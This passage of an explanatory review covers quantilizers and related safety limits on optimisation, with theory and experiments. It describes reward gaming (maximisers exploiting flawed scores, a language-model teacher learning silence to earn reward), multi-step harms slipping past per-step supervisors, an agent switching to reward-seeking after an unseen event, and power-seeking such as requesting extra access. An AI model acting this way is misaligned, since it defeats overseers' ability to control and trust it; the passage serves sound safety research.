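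In his scheme, the system has a probability distribution over what people's true utility function might be, which it could learn from labelled examples of tasks done well and badly. The designer then needs a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how wrong this distribution is on average over ordinary human actions. The designer could, for example, get this bound by testing the system on examples held back from training. The system then chooses the distribution over actions that has the best worst case across all the utility functions the bound allows. In a toy example with 40 policies, the effective q falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as knowledge of the true utility improves.

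If the bound limits the average gap between the proxy and the truth, the best distribution is always a quantilizer, as in Taylor's setting. Gillen instead bounds how much probability the system gives to the true utilities. With this bound, the best distribution sometimes also leaves out the highest-scoring actions, because the estimates there are too noisy. Leaving them out helps here because the designer knows something about where the errors are.

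Generalisation bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions a bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error is estimated at 1.8%. Judging by the fundraiser's figures, overestimating error by a factor of about nine seems tolerable.

Rare disasters are a harder problem. If a test of 10,000 human actions finds no disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Suppose a disaster does harm equal to 1,000 standard deviations of the proxy. Then k could be as high as 0.3, the best q is about 0.41, and the guarantee is only 0.22 standard deviations above the human's average score. Justifying k = 0.01, and with it q = 0.026, would take about 300,000 actions without a disaster. Gillen acknowledges the related limit that training data can include only outcomes people can evaluate. He also expects his method to restrict capabilities until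 much better ways of learning human values exist, and thinks developers will be tempted to bypass it.

One commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objected that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimiser is the best solution to some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality matters only if people face that problem. This seems right, and it applies to Taylor's theorem too. Quantilizing is optimal against harm that could be anywhere, including all on one action. A designer who can rule that out may be able to use a less strict method.

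### Training a system toward a quantilizer

A proposal on the AI Alignment Forum puts quantilizers in a family of such methods. Rényi divergence measures how far a distribution P has moved from a base distribution D, with a parameter α that sets how much weight large probability ratios get:

D_α(P‖D) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[(P(x)/D(x))^(α − 1)].

One then trains a system to maximise E_P[U] − γD_α(P‖D), where γ sets how heavily moving away from the human is penalised. The system imitates the human if γ is very high and pursues the score if γ is very low.

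As α goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of P to the base probability, and the best P is a quantilizer. As α goes to 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence, which averages the log ratio, and the best P multiplies each action's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/γ). If one action scores 10γ more than another, its probability relative to the other then rises by a factor of about 22,000, so the ratio of P to the base probability has no fixed cap. Values of α in between give a mixture of the two behaviours.

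Even with α at infinity, γ differs from the hidden cost in Kosoy's game, because the training objective penalizes the logarithm of the largest ratio, whereas the worst-case harm grows in proportion to the ratio itself. Any tenfold reduction in q, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, adds about 2.3γ to the penalty but multiplies the worst-case harm by ten. A designer would have to tune γ to get the q that the rule above recommends.

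The method also estimates the largest ratio from a batch of samples, which can miss rare actions. Suppose the human takes some action once in a billion times and the trained system takes it once in 10,000. The ratio is 100,000, but a batch of 1,000 samples from the system has about a 90% chance of missing the action. A system trained this way is therefore only approximately a quantilizer, and the 1/q bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

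### Why the base distribution carries the safety

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as harmful as its base, which is reassuring only if the base is very safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

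A uniform distribution over everything the system could bring about is a bad choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies systems that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their goal. Its simplest example is Pac-Man, where the player can die immediately or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximiser survives under four of them. Staying alive keeps more options open, and in this sense most goals favour seeking power.

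They prove that the same holds for quantilizers with a uniform base. In the Pac-Man example, a 0.5-quantilizer picks the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third. Like the maximiser, it is more likely to survive than to die under four of the six assignments. Raising q to weaken the selection doesn't remove this tendency, because at q = 1 the system survives two-thirds of the time whatever its goal.

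By the theorem, if one set of possible outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, contains n copies of a smaller set, then among the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller. The proof requires symmetry, meaning that swapping the outcomes leaves both the set of options and the base distribution unchanged. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of a utility function equally, although designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are less concerning for systems that people can redirect only between immediate actions, rather than between final outcomes.

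A human policy breaks the symmetry, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose an AI can finish a task in one modest way or in 1,000 ways that involve taking over other people's computers. If it picks uniformly at random, it takes over computers 99.9% of the time. If a human would do so only once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that human does so at most once in 10,000 times, whatever its goal. The safety comes from the human's restraint, since the quantilizer only ensures that takeovers are at most 100 times as likely as under the human policy.

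People do seek power in ordinary ways, though, such as saving money, asking for bigger budgets and avoiding being replaced. If one in twenty of a person's plans includes requesting more computer access than the task needs, a 0.05-quantilizer could make that request every time. Whether it does depends on how well those plans score, which neither the 1/q bound nor the power-seeking theorem determines.

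A human base can also become unsafe if the people in it know about the score. *Embedded Agency* calls it adversarial Goodhart when other agents deliberately manipulate a proxy. For example, a school might hire at random from the teachers whose pupils do best in tests. This works reasonably well if only a few teachers drill their pupils for the test at the expense of real learning. But if all of them find out how the school hires and start drilling, the hidden cost is high throughout the base distribution, and even q = 1 gives a bad result. It is therefore safer to record people's behaviour before they have any reason to care about the score.

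## Theory for repeated choices and for a learned model of the human

The 1/q bound covers a single choice from the true human policy. A working system would make many choices in a row, and its base distribution would be a model of the person. Either difference can make harm far more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the person were choosing.

### Selecting at every step

If a system quantilizes at each of T steps, each action can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the human policy, so a whole sequence of actions can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Ten steps at q = 0.5 give a bound of 2^10 = 1,024, about the same as quantilizing once over complete plans at q = 0.001. A hundred steps at q = 0.01 give a bound of 10^200, which is no limit in practice.

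How much this matters depends on how the harm arises. If each step does its own harm regardless of the others, the harms add up. If a clerk answers ten unrelated complaints, each with an expected hidden harm of k, the expected total is 10k, and the quantilizer's expected total is at most 10k/q. The factor stays 1/q however many complaints there are. Taylor analysed this case, in which both the scores and the harms add up across independent choices.

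Other harms need a whole sequence of actions. Suppose embezzling from the shop takes ten steps, such as leaving a payment unrecorded or changing a password, and the clerk has a 30% chance of taking each one for an innocent reason. She completes the sequence about six times in a million (0.3^10). If each step scores well, a system with q = 0.5 takes each one with probability 0.6 and completes the sequence about six times in a thousand (0.6^10). No single action is more than twice as likely as it was for the clerk, so a supervisor who checks actions one at a time will notice very little.

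A designer can limit the ratio for the whole sequence by selecting more weakly at each step. To keep it at 1,000 or less over 100 steps, q must be at least 1,000^(−1/100), or about 0.93, so the system discards only the worst 7% of actions each time. If the steps' scores are independent, normally distributed and add up, this raises the total by about 14 standard deviations of a single step. Quantilizing whole plans at q = 0.001, with the same limit on the ratio, raises it by about 34. But the system then has to predict how each of about 1,000 complete plans would turn out before it acts.

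### Limiting how often the system reaches each state

Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A discount usually makes later rewards count for less.

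The hidden cost becomes a hidden penalty attached to each state. Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let σ be the human policy. If the human's average penalty is at most k, the argument from Kosoy's single-choice game carries over, with shares of time in place of action probabilities. The system should therefore choose the policy that maximises

E[R] − k × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

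where E[R] is its average reward.

For example, a courier spends 90% of her time on main roads, 9% in back streets and 1% crossing a rail yard. A faster policy spends 55%, 40% and 5%. The largest ratio of its share to hers is 5, for the rail yard, so if her average hidden penalty is 0.01, the faster policy's is at most 0.05, however long it runs. The faster policy is guaranteed to do better than hers only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.04.

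In general there is no "top fraction of states" to sample from, because the courier can't reach a customer without passing through the streets in between. Kosoy proves that a best policy still exists and that it depends only on the current state and the time. With a geometric discount, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. She also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it, so quantilizing in this setting isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The algorithm requires knowing the transition probabilities and how often the human visits each state.

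The factor doesn't grow with the number of steps because the penalty applies to each state separately. As a result, the limit doesn't constrain the embezzlement unless the state records how many of the ten steps the clerk has taken. If it does, the final stage is a state she almost never reaches, so the ratio there restrains the system. But the designer has to know which parts of the history matter, because recording all of it creates an enormous number of states. Even two options at each of 100 steps give 2^100 histories.

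Some experiments support limiting states rather than actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained systems on flawed scores for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model responses. In all four, the systems did better on the true goal when penalized for changing which states and actions came up than when penalized for changing the probabilities of actions. This makes sense, because a driver who holds the wheel slightly to the left for a few seconds takes nearly normal actions but ends up in the wrong lane. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is one less than the average ratio over the system's own visits. Limiting it therefore protects less than limiting Kosoy's largest ratio when the harm is all in one state.

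### When some of the rewards are wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied quantilization to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. In its model, the observed reward may be wrong in up to m of the N states. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and from then on observes the maximum reward. The agent samples uniformly from states rather than from a human policy, and a reward threshold δ replaces the fraction q.

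The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that high rewards are common, so that at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. In the worst case, m of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth exactly δ. The average true reward is then at least

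δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). It limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of an agent that knows the true rewards, to 1 − (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, that is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximiser can have a regret close to 1, because it may stay in a corrupt state permanently. Everitt and colleagues prove that regret can also be this high for an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones.

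Most environments don't let an agent collect high rewards by standing still, so it has to choose among strategies. Sampling from the highest-scoring strategies can fail badly, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore samples among strategies that get their reward from separate sets of states. This version often has only a weak guarantee, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

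The simple experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. The standard method Q-learning earned an average true reward of about 0.03 or less. With four goals, the quantilising agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. All three thresholds tested leave the agent only the goals and the corrupt tile to choose from, so choosing among them with equal probability should earn 0.72 with four goals and 0.45 with one. With one goal, the agent earned 0.38 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest, so something other than an equal-probability choice must have affected those runs.

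These results depend on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. With a human base distribution, the number of corrupt states would matter less than how often people end up in them.

### Letting the person judge each short stretch

In Kosoy's scheme for taking over a person's keyboard, the AI quantilizes over short stretches and scores each one by the person's evaluation of the situation at its end. In chess, it would look for a few moves leading to a position that the player would rate as good but would need luck to reach by herself. It would then do the same from the new position. By the end of the game, it could have played much better than she can, even though it never aimed beyond her next evaluation.

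A whole game can still be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the player's own policy, but the selection now favours different sequences. The system would favour all ten embezzlement steps if it scored them by the money they would eventually bring, but when it scores them by the clerk's opinion at the end of each stretch, it favours them only if she likes what she sees. This helps as long as she can see the unrecorded payment.

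One critic pointed out that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad, and that people can also approve of a good move for the wrong reasons. Because computers are so much better at chess, the critic expected people to misjudge a large share of the moves that both they and the computer rate highly. The critic also worried that the AI could steer toward a remote goal through steps that all look harmless. Kosoy replied that the system has no remote goal, since it optimises each stretch only for the evaluation at its end. The critic accepted this but noted that the system then relies heavily on the evaluations.

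Kosoy concedes that such a system would play worse than an unconstrained one and so might not keep up with an unaligned AI, though it might be good enough. She also argues that people may lack information rather than judgement when it comes to the evaluations. For example, a player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search can trust it without understanding it.

This reply works well for chess, where everybody agrees on what counts as winning. It is weaker for a business plan, which no exhaustive search can settle. A good plan might include a year of losses that the owner can't tell apart from failure, and the system would then avoid the plan. Situations that the owner overrates are a bigger danger. If one in twenty of her stretches ends in such a situation, and she rates these the highest, a system with q = 0.05 will end every stretch in one.

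### When the human policy is only a model

A quantilizer built on a learned model is at most 1/q times as likely as the *model* to take any given action. If a person would never do something but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer can do it one time in 100.

Suppose the model puts a share ε of its probability on actions the person would never take. Selection can raise this share to ε/q, so once q is as small as ε, every action the system takes could be one of the model's mistakes. A model with 1% of its probability on such mistakes therefore can't safely be used with q = 0.01, unless there is some reason to think the mistakes score badly.

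The error also tends to grow during use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, describes this problem in behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy demonstrated actions. A small mistake, such as a misaligned grasp, can put the robot in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, so a low error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee success. For a quantilizer, ε is likely to be higher in such situations, and selecting unusual actions makes the system more likely to reach them.

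Ordinary training does little to prevent these errors. It penalises a model heavily for giving zero probability to something the person does, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something she never does. Suppose she never sends a certain email and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence from her to the model is only about 0.001 nats, but the divergence from the model to her is infinite. Training usually reduces the first divergence, while safety depends on something closer to the second.

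### Why simple strategies survive in an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could exploit this gap. It studies reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people, and describes quantilization as a closely related approach. The idealized imitator assigns a weight to every computable account of how the people might behave, giving shorter accounts more weight, and updates the weights as it receives more data.

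Any program that predicts the people well can be given an extra clause that leaves its behaviour unchanged until some event E happens and then makes it pursue the maximum reward. If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The modified program has less weight only because it is longer. If the clause takes Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

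A system can therefore wait for E and then pursue a nearly maximal reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at most about Δ bits, even if the people the imitator learned from would never behave that way. Δ is smallest when the event and the reward are easy to describe, and "add up the rewards" is a very short description.

More data helps very little. The simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex as the record gets longer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

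The construction applies to quantilizers too. Since the imitator gives the switching strategy at least 2^−Δ of its probability, a system that quantilizes over whole courses of action at q = 2^−Δ must score at least as well as that strategy. This q is about one in a million if Δ is 20, and about 10^−30 if Δ is 100. Nobody would use a q as small as 10^−30 for a single choice. The theorem doesn't establish how large Δ would be in a real system, so it doesn't prove that mild quantilization over whole plans is unsafe.

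Selecting at every step is riskier because the selection accumulates, but safer because each step can add only a little. At q = 0.5, the system uses up to one bit of selection per step, so it could reach 100 bits after 100 steps. But each step can at most double an action's probability. If the model gives the first action of the new strategy a probability of one in a million, one step can raise this only to two in a million. The system would have to change gradually, through actions that each look fairly human.

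Some other limits work worse than a limit on KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. With a limit on this distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the imitation.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

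Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. One copy of the model played a student. They trained a second copy to play the teacher, rewarding it when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. They used a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats to limit how far the teacher could move from the original model over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (word pieces).

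With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget, because once a conversation consists of empty turns, the original model predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behaviour but couldn't adopt it completely.

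GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 (e^−10) certain. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the model's training text.

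The silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less change per token. A limit that looks strict for each token can therefore be loose for the whole conversation, as with quantilizing at every step.

The experiment shows that a trained system can redirect an imitator toward a simple behaviour that is rare in people. The theory also requires that the best strategies are generally the simple ones, which the experiment doesn't show. The outcome was no worse than bad teaching.

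A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested checking that outputs look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary would expose a silent teacher, but the commenter said the idea needed testing.

### Allowing only what every plausible model allows

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of models of the person that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true human policy is in the set, no action gets more probability than the person would give it. Any limit on a policy's distance from this imitator then also limits its distance from the person.

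For a quantilizer, this restores the 1/q bound. Suppose two models of the shop clerk are plausible. Both assign 30% probability to a refund and 10% to a replacement, but the second also assigns 5% to falsely promising the customer a gift, which would bring in more customers than any other action.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 55% |
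| Refund | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Replacement | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False promise | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

A 0.2-quantilizer based on the average makes the false promise 12.5% of the time. One based on the lowest probabilities never makes it, and splits its responses evenly between refunds and replacements. It has to ask for help only if the lowest probabilities add up to less than q, so a smaller q would reduce how often it needs to ask, but also weaken the guarantee.

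If the true policy was among the models at the start, suitable settings can keep it in the set with a probability as high as the designer likes. The imitator also requests help less and less often. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator or approximate it well. A handful of separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail in the same situations. They also expect the approach to give only "decently-superhuman performance". The central difficulty of computing the imitator remained in the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025.

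More recently, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a reward maximiser instead of an imitator. The agent believes a huge loss is possible, although its real rewards are never negative. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which can be a person or another AI. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor.

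Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The second result doesn't limit how often the agent repeats things the mentors have done, so it offers less protection than the 1/q bound against harm that is rare but not new. The agent also can't be computed exactly.

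### Asking a text predictor for more than people write

A language model trained on text predicts what text exists, including text that people didn't write. Jermyn warned that when a developer selects hard for the work of a brilliant biologist, the model might instead imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

Quantilizing has the same effect as conditioning the model on the text having scored in the top fraction q. Training with a KL penalty is similar. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the ideal result of such training is the original model's distribution, updated on evidence that the output is good. In both cases, favoring better outputs also changes who is likely to have written them.

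Suppose that one document in 10,000 in a model's predictions comes from an advanced AI, and that these documents score four standard deviations higher than human ones on average. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, selection changes the mix as follows:

| q | Share of selected documents with an AI author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 8% |
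| 0.0001 | 54% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

This doesn't violate the 1/q bound, because the AI's share rises by at most a factor of 1/q, but the base distribution wasn't purely human. An AI author isn't necessarily harmful, so the danger depends on which AI systems the model predicts will exist and what goals it predicts they will have.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) develop this worry at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that as a developer asks for more capable output, the model becomes more likely to predict that an AI wrote it, and that this AI may be misaligned. They advise developers to ask for things that people could plausibly have produced, and to describe circumstances in which a human author is more likely. Following this advice limits capability, because a human is unlikely to have written work far beyond any human's ability.

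One reply to Jermyn was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter had in mind cases where the training data is safe and the task needs little selection. They also thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off between selection and safety. The table supports this, since an AI share of one in a million would still be only about 1% of the selected documents at q = 0.0001.

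Another commenter proposed raising the standard gradually. A developer would ask for the work of a fairly good biologist, add the best results to the training data, and repeat, so that the model's output for the same request slowly improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but he didn't find it very comforting, because a series of small improvements could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous misaligned system.

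## Experiments with demonstrations and games played by humans

Carey tested quantilization directly in 2019, using recordings of people playing three simple computer games. In each game, he gave the learning systems a deliberately flawed score and judged the results by a different one. His experiments therefore measure both how capable quantilizers are and how much harm the flawed score misses.

### Three games with flawed scores

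| Game | Recordings | Proxy utility | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Finishing quickly |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance covered |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own points | Points minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers |

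Carey played Mountain Car himself, recorded Hopper with a student volunteer over about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. (His breakdown of the Hopper recordings by player adds up to 3,735, a hundred short of his total.)

For each quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy what the players did in them. He trained an imitator on all the recordings. For comparison, he trained a reinforcement learner to maximise the proxy in each game. He ran each quantilizer with five random seeds.

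All the maximisers gamed their scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers earned higher true scores than the maximisers in all three games.

The quantilizers did much less well against the imitator than against the maximisers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q scored about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the maximisers but not for the imitators.

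Hopper is a good example of how quantilization is supposed to work. In the human recordings, players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean, the proxy, selected for good play. The maximiser leaned far beyond the range of human play, where lean was a terrible guide to how well it hopped.

Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee covers only Video Pinball, where whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower the true score. The theorem limits this hidden penalty but doesn't guarantee an improvement on imitation, so the poor result there doesn't contradict it. However, lowering q produced no clear rise even in the proxy score. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score can never fall as q shrinks, so the trained networks were probably poor approximations of quantilizers, which makes the pinball result better evidence about the difficulty of copying people than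 about the hidden penalty.

### A small q needs a lot of data

Carey's text gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption to his results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discrepancy matters because the one clear win over imitation came at 0.01, which is outside the range in the text. If the caption is right, the quantilizers had roughly this many recordings to learn from:

| q | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
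|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
| 0.25 | 225 | 959 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 384 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 38 | 4 |

The strictest pinball quantilizer was trained on about four recordings, while the imitator was trained on 380. Comparing the two therefore mixes the benefit of better examples with the disadvantage of having fewer. The Hopper experiment had ten times as many recordings as the pinball experiment and used much smaller networks, which may be why strong selection worked there.

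Ranking recordings also favors lucky games. A quantilizer should rank actions by the score they bring on average, but Carey's method ranked recordings by the score each one achieved. If a pinball player's best game was due in large part to lucky bounces, the network learns little about playing well by copying it.

Both problems would be less serious if the designer trained the imitator on all the recordings and left the selection until the system acts. The system could then draw many possible actions from the imitator and choose among the best, although it would need some way to predict how well each action would turn out.

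The Hopper systems also departed from the theory by averaging actions. For each joint, the network predicted how likely a person was to push it forward, push it back or leave it alone, and the system applied the average of these. If people push forward half the time and back half the time, the average is no push, which nobody chose. The 1/q bound doesn't cover such a system, because the system takes actions that have zero probability under the human policy. Averaging can also cancel out players' individual errors, so some of the systems' performance may come from averaging rather than selection.

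### Chess and Go programs that stay close to people

Researchers have done larger experiments with game programs that start from a model of human play and search for winning moves, with a penalty for departing from the model. These programs aren't quantilizers, because the penalty uses KL divergence, which doesn't cap how many times more likely a move can become than it was under the model. But the experiments are evidence on whether a system can be both human-like and stronger than its human model.

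Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, began with Maia, a set of neural networks that predict human moves on the chess website Lichess. Each network learned from about 10 million games between players in a narrow rating range. For Go, the researchers trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. They then added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. A parameter sets how closely the search follows the human model.

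The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program's first choice was the move the human played. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points.

| Search setting | Chess, players rated about 1100 | Chess, players rated about 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| 10 (closest to the model) | 51.2 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
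| 2 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 (furthest from the model) | 47.4 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search made the programs better at predicting people and also much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the plain imitator while still matching human moves more often than it did. This is probably because good players look ahead and the imitator doesn't. That fits the table, where predicting strong chess players' moves benefits from more search than predicting weak players' moves does.

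Selecting harder always moves a system away from human behaviour if the base distribution is the exact human policy, because q = 1 then reproduces the person. If the base is an imperfect model, a little selection can correct some of its errors and bring the system closer to the person. This effect is small, about one percentage point for the stronger chess players, and it reverses when the search moves too far from the model.

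The win rates also overstate how far these programs exceed people. The Maia network trained on players rated from 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of points weaker than those players in most kinds of game. A 90% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 380 points on the usual Elo scale, so the search may have done little more than close this gap. Jacob and colleagues expected the search to help match players of that standard, but they didn't test the programs against people.

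Agreement with human moves is also a weak test of safety, because a program could match people's choices in 54% of positions and still occasionally make a move no person would make. Jacob and colleagues found that search, after some adjustment, also improved predictions of the whole distribution of human moves, but this measure is still an average and could miss rare departures from human play.

The chess search approximately penalises the divergence from the human model to the program. Like the ordinary training of an imitator, this penalty does little to discourage actions that people almost never take. If a program spent 90% of its turns on a move to which the model gives a one-in-a-million chance, and otherwise chose as the model does, this divergence would be only about 2.3 nats, while the divergence from the program to the model would be about 12.1 nats. Jacob and colleagues used the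 second divergence for their next game and found that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical for their purposes, but it would be critical for a designer worried about rare disasters.

### Diplomacy, where the other players matter

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously. Winning is almost impossible without help from other players, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

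Jacob and colleagues' program considers up to 30 moves that an imitator of human players rates most likely. It estimates how well each would do and weighs this against a KL penalty of strength λ. This roughly multiplies each move's human probability by e^(U/λ), where U is the expected score from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the program agreed with human moves about as often as the imitator did but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% better than a search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves.

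These settings differ greatly in how closely they hold the program to human play. Suppose the imitator rates one move as 500,000 times less likely than another. At λ = 0.1, the program would be equally likely to play either move only if the unlikely one had an expected score 1.3 points higher, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.001, an advantage of 0.013 is enough. Most of the restraint at this setting probably comes from the list of 30 candidates, which excludes very unlikely moves much as limiting a quantilizer to the support of its base distribution does.

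Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained agents through self-play, with the penalty for moving away from human play applied throughout. They made two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, which were trained with penalties of different strengths. They ran a tournament of 200 games involving 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The players knew that a program was present but not which player it was.

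| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best replies to an imitator | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

An equal share of the score would be about 14%, and the margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group, but they say the margins are too wide to show that it is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. They trained their human model on the play of the better-rated half of the players in about 46,000 online games, so the programs didn't start from average play.

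Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose versions of Diplodocus as the strongest and the most human-like agents. One described Diplodocus-Low as "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like". Another thought the same agent was very weak, so these opinions call for some caution.

The human model affected the agents mainly through their training. Both versions used λ = 0.0001 for nearly all of their tournament moves, so an advantage of about 0.0013 in expected score could outweigh a move being 500,000 times less likely under the human model. But training had already shaped their estimates of how games would unfold and the list of moves they considered. As training went on, agents trained without a penalty became steadily worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting them well and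 its score improved considerably.

DORA learned entirely from self-play, and its method had already produced superhuman results in a two-player version of the game. Against six human opponents, it scored slightly less than an equal share. The experts thought it picked pointless fights and misjudged what people would do. So staying close to human behaviour can increase capability in a task that depends on other people's cooperation. The usual trade-off, in which moving away from human behaviour improves performance but reduces safety, applies best to tasks that a system can do alone.

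### Stronger play without a score

Systems can also outplay the people they learned from without using any score. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in records of human chess games on Lichess. Each network's training data included only games by players rated at or below a fixed ceiling. The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but a network with a ceiling of 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data.

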